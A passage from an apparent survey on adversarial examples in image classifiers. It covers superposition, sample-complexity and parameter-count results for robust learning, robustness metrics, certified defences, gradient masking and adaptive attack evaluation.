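Superposition doesn't cause all of the decline. Networks with one class per dimension have no superposition, yet the one with five classes does worse than the one with two, presumably because the leading totals are closer together when there are more classes. But the number of classes can't explain why robust accuracy was 87.2% for ten classes in five dimensions and only 11.1% for eight classes in two. In this task, overlap is clearly enough to make a network vulnerable.

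### Superposition in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also changed superposition in realistic networks, which Gorton and Lewis could not do. They trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, and inserted a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they measured how much each class direction overlaps with the direction from the original class to the wrong one, and estimated how far the pixel changes push each class's score. Leaving out the original and wrong classes, the correlation between the two measures on CIFAR-10 was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer, which have different architectures, showed the same trend.

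Some of this correlation follows from the architecture, because the pixel changes affect every class score through the same narrow layer, and with two dimensions the two lists can differ in only a few ways. The correlation describes which classes an attack disturbs, but not how often the attack succeeds. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks at an L-infinity budget of 2/255 is a better test of that.

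| Dimensions before the output | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but robust accuracy hardly changed. It fell as a share of clean accuracy, because the attack made about 80% of the correct answers wrong in the narrowest networks and about 85% in the widest.

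Stevinson and colleagues conclude from these figures that vulnerability is not just a symptom of limited capacity, because accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose and fell with clean accuracy while robust accuracy stayed low. The figures are also evidence against the claim that overlap between classes causes most of the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers, but they don't rule out superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not alter. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that attacks use whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and that superposition may be the main weakness only where capacity is limited.

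### Changing robustness and measuring superposition

Other experiments test the reverse, whether making a network more robust reduces superposition. Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training on their toy networks. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it took perturbations 80% as long as the input. Gorton and Lewis used perturbations of 10% and also found fewer features per dimension. In an example they examined closely, the average interference in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one.

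In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making the network drop its non-robust features. Elimadi tested this on the same kind of toy network, with 30 strong features that reach values of up to 6 and 70 weak ones that reach at most 0.2. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary networks dropped none at the two highest levels. However, the paper's settings imply an attack with an L2 length of around 1, several times the largest value of a weak feature. A network loses little by dropping features that the attack can overwhelm, so the result may not carry over to milder attacks. Also, unlike the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, these features don't predict a class label.

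Nobody can directly identify the true features of a large network, so the experiments on realistic networks use sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that learn a long list of directions and try to reconstruct each state of a layer from a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained them on ImageNet ResNet18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. More robust networks had smaller reconstruction errors for the same number of active directions, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. They say they know of no other explanation, but robust networks might also have simpler internal states that vary along fewer directions. Such states would be easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap.

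They also found that PGD raised the average number of active directions in the last stage of a network from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by disturbing many features at once. But FGSM raised the average only to 128, even though FGSM also fools ordinary ImageNet networks much of the time.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained less favourable results with a different measure. They calculate each direction's share $p_i$ of the total activity in the autoencoder and define the number of effective features as

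$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}.$$

A hundred equally active features count as 100, while two features with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values taken directly from the weights.

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition everywhere. Bereska and colleagues found that the effect depended on the task and the size of the network. The number of effective features rose by up to 100% on problems with two classes and fell by up to 60% on problems with ten. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features, and networks with 512 gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers rose as much as fourfold. They suggest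 that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, and that one without it has to remove them.

### How far the measurements can be trusted

The two ResNet-18 studies used different datasets and measures, so they don't contradict each other outright, but both measures are indirect. Bereska and colleagues report that with weak regularization, their feature count kept growing as they enlarged the autoencoder, because it split single features into several. They recommend comparing networks measured in the same way rather than relying on absolute numbers. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic problem, which is that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

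Counting features also doesn't measure how harmfully they overlap. A robust network might hold more features in a safer arrangement, and Gorton and Lewis found that adversarially trained toy networks were often more robust than their features per dimension would suggest. This could reconcile the superposition view with the growth in features that Bereska and colleagues observed. But the view would then be harder to test, because it would no longer predict whether the number of features should rise or fall.

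### Fragile networks with room to spare

Networks can mix features even when they have enough dimensions to keep them separate. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that, in a simplified setting, gradient descent tends to give each hidden neuron a weighted average of several useful features. It builds on an earlier proof that training can produce a network that has perfect accuracy on clean inputs but misclassifies them after small L2 perturbations, even though robust networks exist for the same data.

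A small example shows why averaging is fragile. Suppose there are 100 features at right angles in 100 dimensions, 50 for each class, and every input contains exactly one of them at strength 1. One rule adds up the strengths of the first class's features and subtracts those of the second. It classifies every input correctly, with a score of +1 or −1, but changing all 100 strengths by slightly more than 0.01 reverses the answer. That perturbation has an L2 length of about 0.1. Another rule picks the class of the strongest feature. To reverse its answer, an attacker has to lower the true feature by about 0.5 and raise one from the other class by about 0.5, which is a perturbation of length about 0.71.

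A sufficiently wide network can implement either rule, and both are perfectly accurate without an attack, so training for accuracy alone does not favor the robust one. A wider network would have more room for features, but the extra width would not by itself stop gradient descent from averaging.

This counts against the idea that superposition is necessary for adversarial examples. Nakkiran's black and white images also count against it, because a network became fragile by fitting wrong labels even though the task required only one feature. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that we don't yet know how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks.

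### Rival explanation or underlying mechanism

Superposition is compatible with the linear and geometric views. Near-linearity explains why following the gradient works, and the arrangement of features determines which directions the network is sensitive to. High-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, which makes superposition worthwhile. Stevinson and colleagues also expect attacks that exploit superposition to leave the data manifold, because natural images don't combine features in the ways that produce the most interference.

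This view conflicts with the account based on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a feature's robustness depends on how it relates to the labels in the data and on which perturbations are allowed. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its direction.

Superposition alone does not easily explain the relabelling experiment, because a perturbation that merely exploited one network's overlaps should not teach a new network to recognise cats. Gorton and Lewis reply that such perturbations are made up of useful features that interfere with one another, so a new network can learn from them. This would probably require different networks to arrange their features in similar ways, which Stevinson and colleagues observed when features in the training data were strongly correlated.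 Nakkiran's perturbations, which fooled one network and almost no others, may rely on overlaps peculiar to that network, but Nakkiran did not measure how the networks stored their features.

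## Fifth view: robust learning needs more data, size or computation

The work on feature averaging showed that a network can learn a fragile rule even when it could represent a robust one. The fifth view generalises this finding. It holds that robust classifiers exist, but that finding one takes more examples, parameters or computation than finding an accurate one. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, the data suffice but the computation is infeasible, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The inevitability theorems support the first possibility, but the robustness of human vision counts against it.

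### One example or many

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, started from the finding that robustness on CIFAR-10 training images carried over poorly to test images. Their adversarially trained network classified every training image correctly even under attack, but its accuracy on test images was only 47% under attack and about 87% without it.

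To see whether a shortage of data could cause this, they analysed an artificial task with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example is $y\theta$ plus random noise, where $\theta$ is an unknown list of $d$ numbers, each typically about 1 in size. The noise in each value has standard deviation $\sigma$, which may grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$.

Suppose $d$ is 10,000, every entry of $\theta$ is +1 or −1, and $\sigma$ is 5. A learner that has seen one example can multiply it by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. New examples of class +1 then score 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so fewer than one in 10,000 scores below zero. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average absolute value is about 4. An attacker who moves each input value by 0.25 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by about 10,200, so the classifier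 gets roughly half the examples wrong.

Averaging several examples shrinks the noise in the weights and leaves the signal alone. Here three or four examples are enough. With 100 million dimensions and $\sigma=50$, one example still suffices for ordinary accuracy, but robustness takes more than 100. In general, Schmidt and colleagues prove that for budgets $\epsilon$ between about $d^{-1/4}$ and a small constant, the number $n$ of examples that robust learning needs satisfies

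$$c_1\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\ \le\ n\ \le\ c_2\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d ,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. For comparison, $\sqrt d$ is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images and 388 for ImageNet photographs.

The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm. Given the training examples, the best prediction for a new example of class +1 is a bell curve centred on some point $\bar z$, and for class −1 it is the same curve centred on $-\bar z$. If the training examples are few and noisy, every entry of $\bar z$ is small. An attacker who can change each entry of an input by the size of the largest entry of $\bar z$ can subtract $\bar z$ from examples of class +1 and add it to examples of class −1. Both curves are then centred on zero, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

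The gap depends on the data, though. In a second model, every value is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and also for robust accuracy at any budget below 1, because rounding each value to the nearer of +1 and −1 erases the perturbation. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and a similar thresholding step greatly reduced how many examples networks needed to become robust on them. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

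### When robustness costs no extra data

Learning theorists usually want a guarantee that holds for every distribution of data. Their standard measure of difficulty in this setting is the VC dimension $v$ of a class of classifiers, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to $v$.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that robust learning can need arbitrarily more examples than ordinary learning, or be impossible, although tolerating a small share of harmful perturbations can bring the number needed back down. The impossibility applies to learners that must choose their answer from the class. In 2019 Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved that such learners can fail even when $v$ is 1. Adversarial training is a learner of this kind, since it outputs a single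 network of a fixed design. The three also showed that a learner free to combine several classifiers always succeeds, but their guarantee could require a number of examples exponential in $v$.

Two papers from 2026 removed that exponential data requirement. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, both train many robust classifiers on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. An attacker then needs one perturbation that fools half of the classifiers at once, though each may be easy to fool on its own. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave out each training example in turn and show that, if some classifier in the class is perfectly robust on the data, the vote fails on at most $60v$ of the omitted examples, however many there are. With $v=10$ and 60,000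 examples, that is at most 1%. In the worst case, robust learning therefore needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to constant factors.

This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result. Linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions have a VC dimension of about $d$, so the worst-case guarantee allows far more than $\sqrt d$ examples. The gap between ordinary and robust learning in their result appears because their ordinary task is unusually easy, and ordinary classification of natural images may be too.

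Reducing the data needed can also increase the computation needed. Montasser proves that for some classes, even with unlimited examples, the learner has to train about $2^{v+1}$ robust classifiers, which is over two million for $v=20$. The number is much smaller for linear classifiers and many other natural classes.

### Tasks with a robust solution that is hard to find

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which computation is the only obstacle to robust learning. They first show that a modest amount of data is enough when a task has a finite list of candidate classifiers, at least one of them robust. A few examples can rule out any particular bad candidate with high confidence, and the number needed to rule out all of them grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list. For $2^{1000}$ candidates, that means on the order of 1,000 examples, but testing the candidates one by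 one would be infeasible.

Their hard task hides the difference between the classes from anyone who looks only at averages. Consider two distributions of a single number:

- −1 or +1, each with probability 1/2
- $-\sqrt3$, 0 or $\sqrt3$, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6

Both distributions have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no skew, like a standard normal distribution, but they share no values. The averages of their powers first differ at the fourth power (1 against 3). Versions with more points can match the normal distribution's averages for as many powers as one likes. Bubeck and colleagues blur the points slightly to smooth the distributions, and place independent copies along several secret directions in a space of $d$ dimensions. Every other direction contains normal noise.

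Someone who knows the secret directions can separate the classes by a wide margin, but a learner has to search for them. The proof covers statistical query algorithms, which have no access to individual examples. Each query returns only the average of some function over the data, with a small error. Most standard training methods, including gradient descent, work this way. There are exponentially many possible sets of secret directions, all nearly at right angles to one another, and each query can rule out only a tiny fraction of them. The learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are extremely precise.

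So far the task is hard even without an attacker. The last step adds a coordinate that equals 0 in the first class and a small number $\rho$ in the second. A simple linear method can then quickly find a perfectly accurate classifier that reads this coordinate. An attacker with a budget above $\rho$ can overwrite it, and then only the hidden directions help. The coordinate is a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and a learner has a good reason to rely on it here because the robust alternative is too hard to learn.

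The task is artificial, and Bubeck and colleagues call a similar result for natural data the most important open question. Their result was also restricted to statistical-query algorithms. A few months later, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) described a task that is hard for every efficient algorithm to learn, under a standard cryptographic assumption, although a classifier exists that tolerates perturbations about as large as the examples themselves.

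According to *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (November 2026), an efficient algorithm can nearly match the accuracy of the best classifier in a class of robust functions, even when no function in the class fits the data perfectly. But the classifier it produces may itself be fragile, so any remaining difficulty is in making that classifier robust. The paper raises the question of whether some robust classes can be learned efficiently only if the resulting classifier is allowed to be fragile.

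### The law of robustness

Third, robust learning can require a larger model. A model generally needs about $n$ parameters to fit $n$ data points, just as $n$ equations need $n$ unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting them smoothly can take about $nd$ parameters, where $d$ is the dimension of the data.

They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the L2 length of the change in the input that caused it. If a model outputs +1 for an image, the sign of the output is its answer and its Lipschitz constant is $L$, then no perturbation shorter than $1/L$ can change the answer. The theorem concerns noisy labels, meaning labels that the input does not fully determine. Any model with $p$ parameters that fits such labels more closely than the noise should allow has, up to constants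 and logarithms,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

For a million images with 1,000 values each, scaled to a typical length of 1, a million parameters are enough for an ordinary fit. With that many parameters, the bound is $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32, so the guaranteed safe distance is at most 3% of an image's length. The bound falls to 10 with ten million parameters and to about 3 with 100 million. It reaches 1 only with a billion parameters, a thousand times what ordinary fitting needs.

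The proof first considers a single function, fixed before the data are drawn. It assumes that the images satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure in which the outputs of any smooth function cluster tightly around their average. To fit labels that are half +1 and half −1, the function has to be far from its average on many of the images. The probability of that is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$ for one image and about $e^{-nd/L^2}$ for all $n$ together. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ distinct functions, again ignoring logarithms. One of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

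The bound is essentially the best possible, because a model can reach it by placing a smooth bump at each training image. Each bump needs $d$ numbers for its position and one for its label, so $n(d+1)$ parameters suffice. But in high dimensions, a new random image is far from every bump, and the model outputs zero for it, so fitting the training data smoothly does not guarantee robust accuracy on new images. Bubeck and Sellke leave open how the two are related. *Does Order Matter* (2026) examines this question.

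### How much size the law really demands

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with real datasets, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". They replaced the number of pixels with a smaller effective dimension, since images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow. For the 60,000 MNIST digits, an effective dimension of 15 to 150 gives one to ten million parameters. Madry and colleagues had found that robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, well above the 100 million to one billion that robust networks had at the time.

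The ImageNet figure assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40, which would give only 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. They warn that such estimates may not be the right ones for their theorem, but whether the networks were too small depends on which estimate is used.

The factor $d$ also depends on how strongly the data concentrate. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, extends the law to data with heavier tails, as long as a measure of complexity, roughly $p$ times a logarithm, is at most 61 times $n$. Far above that limit, the guarantee weakens to about $n\sqrt d/p$, and Peter constructs data for which this weakening occurs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the concentration assumption for data in a bounded region, but its bound lacks the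 factor $d$. That loss is large in the example of a million images with 1,000 values each, where $d$ is 1,000.

| Assumption about the data | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant | Parameters at which the bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry (Bubeck and Sellke) | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ | 1 billion |
| Heavier tails, $p$ far above $n$ (Peter) | $n\sqrt d/p$ | 32 million |
| Bounded region only (*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*) | $\sqrt{n/p}$ | 1 million |

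The original proof of the law needs a limit on the size of the weights, and Bubeck and Sellke show that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can break the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves that two-layer ReLU networks obey it up to a logarithmic factor, however large their weights, when the inputs are Gaussian or spread evenly over a sphere. Each ReLU creates a crease in the function, and creases along different planes cannot cancel, so a smooth function can have only gentle creases. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes roughly one hidden neuron per example. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law from numerical outputs to classifiers, where too few parameters lead to scores that change steeply with the input or to low confidence.

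Bubeck and Sellke point out that their law doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level, before the model fits the noise, and that experiments have confirmed the benefit of stopping early. Their theorem also concerns perturbations measured in L2, while most tests use L-infinity.

### What more scale should do

If the fifth view is right, robustness should improve steadily with scale, whereas the inevitability theorems set limits that no amount of data or computation can lift. Each further gain should, however, require a larger increase in scale. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, doubling the perturbation budget that a classifier must withstand takes four times as many examples. Under the law of robustness, halving the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant takes four times as many parameters. Bubeck and Sellke cite several experiments in which larger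 networks gained more in robust accuracy than in clean accuracy, as the fifth view would predict.

The forecast is different if robust learning is computationally hard. If the computation needed doubled with every added dimension, for instance, a thousandfold increase would allow only about ten more dimensions. Progress would then stall long before data or parameters became the limit, unless robust learning is easier on natural images than on the constructed tasks.

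The theorems also do not show that scale is enough, because a lower bound gives a necessary condition for robustness, not a sufficient one. Peter cites a proof by Bombari and colleagues that random feature models, in which only the last layer is trained, stay fragile however many parameters they have. CLIP was trained on an enormous collection of images, yet it still has the high-dimensional perceptual manifolds that Salvatore and colleagues link to fragility. The case for scale therefore applies to robust training, and ordinary training on more images may help little.

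## How success and robustness are measured

Much of the evidence for and against the five explanations consists of success rates and robust accuracies. These figures depend on which images the experimenters count, how large a perturbation they allow and how good their attack is, so the same network can look robust in one paper and fragile in another.

### Six images, four scores

Suppose a test set has six images. The model classifies five correctly, and the smallest perturbations that fool it on those five have sizes 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9. It misclassifies the sixth without any perturbation. In the formulas below, $d_i$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model on image $i$ (0 for the sixth), $N$ is the number of images, $N_c$ is the number the model classifies correctly before any attack, and # means "the number of images with". The budget $\epsilon$ is 4.

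| Measure | Formula | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | $\#\{0<d_i\le\epsilon\}/N_c$ | 3/5 = 60% | How often can the attacker spoil a correct answer? |
| Robust accuracy | $\#\{d_i>\epsilon\}/N$ | 2/6 = 33% | How often is the model right whatever the attacker does? |
| Raw error under attack | $\#\{d_i\le\epsilon\}/N$ | 4/6 = 67% | How often is the model wrong, for any reason? |
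| Mean smallest perturbation | $\sum_i d_i/N_c$ | 21/5 = 4.2 | How far must the attacker move an average image? |

Papers define "success rate" differently. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides by all the images and includes those the model misclassified before the attack, so it would report 67% here. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), some papers count any altered image that the model classifies differently from the original, whether or not the original answer was right.

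The mean smallest perturbation needs no budget, but a few very robust images can dominate it. If the last image needed a perturbation of 90 instead of 9, the mean would jump from 4.2 to 20.4, while robust accuracy at a budget of 4 would stay at 33%. The median, which is 3 in both cases, is steadier. Carlini and colleagues also define a worst-case loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

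which takes into account how confidently wrong the attacker can make the model. Adversarial training tries to lower this quantity.

### Accuracy at every budget

A curve of robust accuracy against budget contains more information than any of these single numbers. In the example, the curve starts at the clean accuracy of 83%, falls to 67% at a budget of 1, 50% at 2, 33% at 3 and 17% at 6, and reaches zero at 9. The area under it is $21/6=3.5$, which is the mean smallest perturbation when the image that the model misclassifies without any perturbation counts as 0.

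*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to test at only one budget. Durgule adversarially trained two copies of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, one with a budget of 0.1 of the pixel range and the other with 0.2. Their robust accuracies were 73% and 75% when tested at 0.1, but 8% and 68% when tested at 0.2.

Durgule also recorded every step of the PGD attacks and argues that differences in robustness show up in the number of steps before the first wrong answer, but not in the average loss along the way. The evidence about average loss is weak, because the two networks' similar averages (0.39 and 0.44) came from attacks with the smaller budget, at which the networks were about equally robust anyway. The step count did clearly separate both networks from an ordinary one, which typically failed at the first step.

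### Certificates, estimates and probabilities

An attack that finds a fooling perturbation of size 3 proves that $d_i$ is at most 3. If an attack finds nothing, a better one may still succeed. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value, as Salvatore and colleagues note. The exact value is impractical to compute for large networks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing it is NP-hard (no efficient method is known) even for networks with a single layer.

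Certified methods give a lower bound. One that works on large networks is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and outputs the class that gets the most votes. Suppose the right class wins a share $p$ of the noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of copies. It does the most damage when the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to $\delta$, and even then the right class keeps a share of

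$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This share stays above one half, so the vote cannot change, as long as the L2 length of $\delta$ is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=99\%$, the certified radius $R$ is 0.58. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images on which the vote is correct and $R$ is at least $r$.

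The guarantee covers every attack, including those not yet invented, but it is narrow. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and holds only with high confidence because the method estimates $p$ from a finite number of votes. On an ImageNet photograph, a perturbation of length 0.58 spread evenly over the 150,528 values changes each by less than 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes certified radii as typically smaller than imperceptible perturbations and the computation required as substantial. Carlini and colleagues add that such proofs apply to particular images, so high certified accuracy on a test set does not guarantee robustness on a new image.

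CLEVER, by Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues, estimates a lower bound without running an attack. Let $g(x)$ be the score of the right class minus the score of a rival. If the slope of $g$ is never steeper than $L$ near the image, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least

$$\frac{g(x)}{L}$$

to make the rival win. CLEVER measures the slope at random points around the image and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope from these samples. With a margin of 2 and an estimated slope of 4, the result is 0.5. If the samples missed a spot where the slope is 8, the real bound is only 0.25. Zhang and Li describe CLEVER as the first measure of robustness that does not depend on an attack, but it still depends on informative gradients. A network that rounds its input has a slope of zero at almost every sampled point, so it would get an excellent score however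 fragile it was.

Probabilistic robustness replaces the worst perturbation with a random one. An image counts as robust if

$$\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]\ge 1-\kappa ,$$

where $\delta$ is a random perturbation within the budget and $\kappa$ is the failure rate that the experimenter tolerates. This is a sensible measure for accidents such as sensor noise, and sampling makes it cheap to estimate unless $\kappa$ is tiny.

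Random testing is of little use for measuring robustness to attackers. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, and a 95% chance takes about three billion, whereas an attacker searches for the failure directly. Ford and colleagues similarly calculate that a model that correctly classifies 99% of noisy copies of a photograph can still misclassify an image very close to the original.

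### The survey's test on Inception V3

Zhang and Li's white-box test on Inception V3 shows how researchers compared attacks in the late 2010s. In untargeted attacks, FGSM succeeded 74.6% of the time and its many-step version 99.1%. The many-step version succeeded in 85.4% of targeted attacks. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, raised the many-step rates to 100% for untargeted attacks and 99.3% for targeted ones. DeepFool, which repeatedly moves toward the estimated nearest decision boundary, also reached 100%.

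These attacks did not share a perturbation limit. FGSM changed each pixel value by about 15 levels out of 255 on average, the momentum method by 13.5 and DeepFool by 0.5. FGSM is clearly the weakest of the three, since it used the largest perturbations and still failed most often. The table does not show whether the plain many-step method or the momentum method is stronger, because the one with the higher success rate also used larger perturbations.

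The choice of images also affects the measured success rate. Zhang and Li drew 1,000 images at random, and Inception V3 has a clean accuracy of about 78%, so it probably misclassified around 220 of them before any attack. If these were counted as successful attacks, FGSM caused errors on only about 67% of the images the model had classified correctly.

The survey also claims that the success rate is generally "inversely proportional to the magnitude of perturbations". This cannot be true of a single attacker whose perturbation budget grows. Every perturbation that fits a budget of 4 also fits a budget of 5, so the best possible success rate can only rise or stay level. If the success rate falls as the budget grows, Carlini and colleagues treat that as a sign that the attack is flawed. A plain FGSM attack can do worse with a larger budget because it always takes the full step and may overshoot,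 but an attacker can choose a smaller step. Zhang and Li support their claim by comparing FGSM with stronger methods that need smaller perturbations, which shows a difference between attacks rather than an effect of perturbation size.

### Label leaking

Zhang and Li attribute FGSM's weakness partly to label leaking, in which a model correctly classifies adversarial examples because the perturbation gives away the true label. A linear classifier with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, shows how this can happen. If its weights are $w$, FGSM adds

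$$-\epsilon\,y\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$$

to each image. Every image of the first class gets the same pattern, and every image of the second class gets its negative. A model that trains on such images can learn to recognise the pattern and read the label from it, without learning anything about the picture.

Alexey Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples classified new FGSM examples more accurately than clean images. The networks could infer the true label from the perturbation, which had been computed using that label. The resulting robust accuracy is not a valid measure of robustness, because another attack would not leave the same clue. One remedy is to compute the gradient from the model's predicted label, so that the perturbation adds no information about the true label beyond the model's own prediction. Another is to use a many-step attack, whose perturbations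 are harder to decode.

However, label leaking is a poor explanation for the 74.6%. The survey's Inception V3 network was trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, so it could not have learned the pattern. The simpler explanation is that a single long step follows a curved loss poorly.

### Masked gradients

A defence can also make an attack fail by removing useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples, which is known as gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest of 16 levels before classifying the image. A very small change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it to choose a direction, even though the decision boundary may be as close to the image as before.

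*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sorts defences that obfuscate gradients into three types and shows how to bypass each.

- Some defences use operations such as rounding, which have no useful slope. The attacker runs the real defence forwards to compute the loss, but treats the rounding step as if it returned its input unchanged when computing the gradient. The result is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps.
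- Some transform the image at random, so each gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some run a long internal loop, through which gradients shrink to nothing or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all presented as resistant to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's new attacks cut the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%, and the seventh's to 55%. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the other two, kept a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10.

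Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

None of these five should happen if the gradient-based attack is working properly, but their absence does not show that it is. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, with particular attention to defences that inject random noise into the network.

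### Checklists and adaptive attacks

The much longer checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 tells researchers to state exactly what the attacker knows and may do, to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to release their code and trained models. It also includes checks on the attack itself. For instance, if doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the attack was stopped too early. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually stop improving within 100 or 1,000 steps, but attacks on some defences have needed a million.

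With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no defence can do better than guessing. If a paper reports higher accuracy at that budget, its attack is faulty.

Researchers should also combine attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools a model on the first half of the test images and another on the second half. Each alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds every time. The correct figure is

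$$\frac1N\sum_{x}\ \min_{a}\ c\big(a(x)\big),$$

where $a$ runs over the attacks and $c$ is 1 if the model classifies the attacked image correctly and 0 if not.

Carlini and colleagues insist that following the list is neither necessary nor sufficient. They consider it essential to test a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed specifically to break it. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included one, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this had made evaluations reliable. It attacked thirteen defences from major conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them, in most cases to that of an undefended model.

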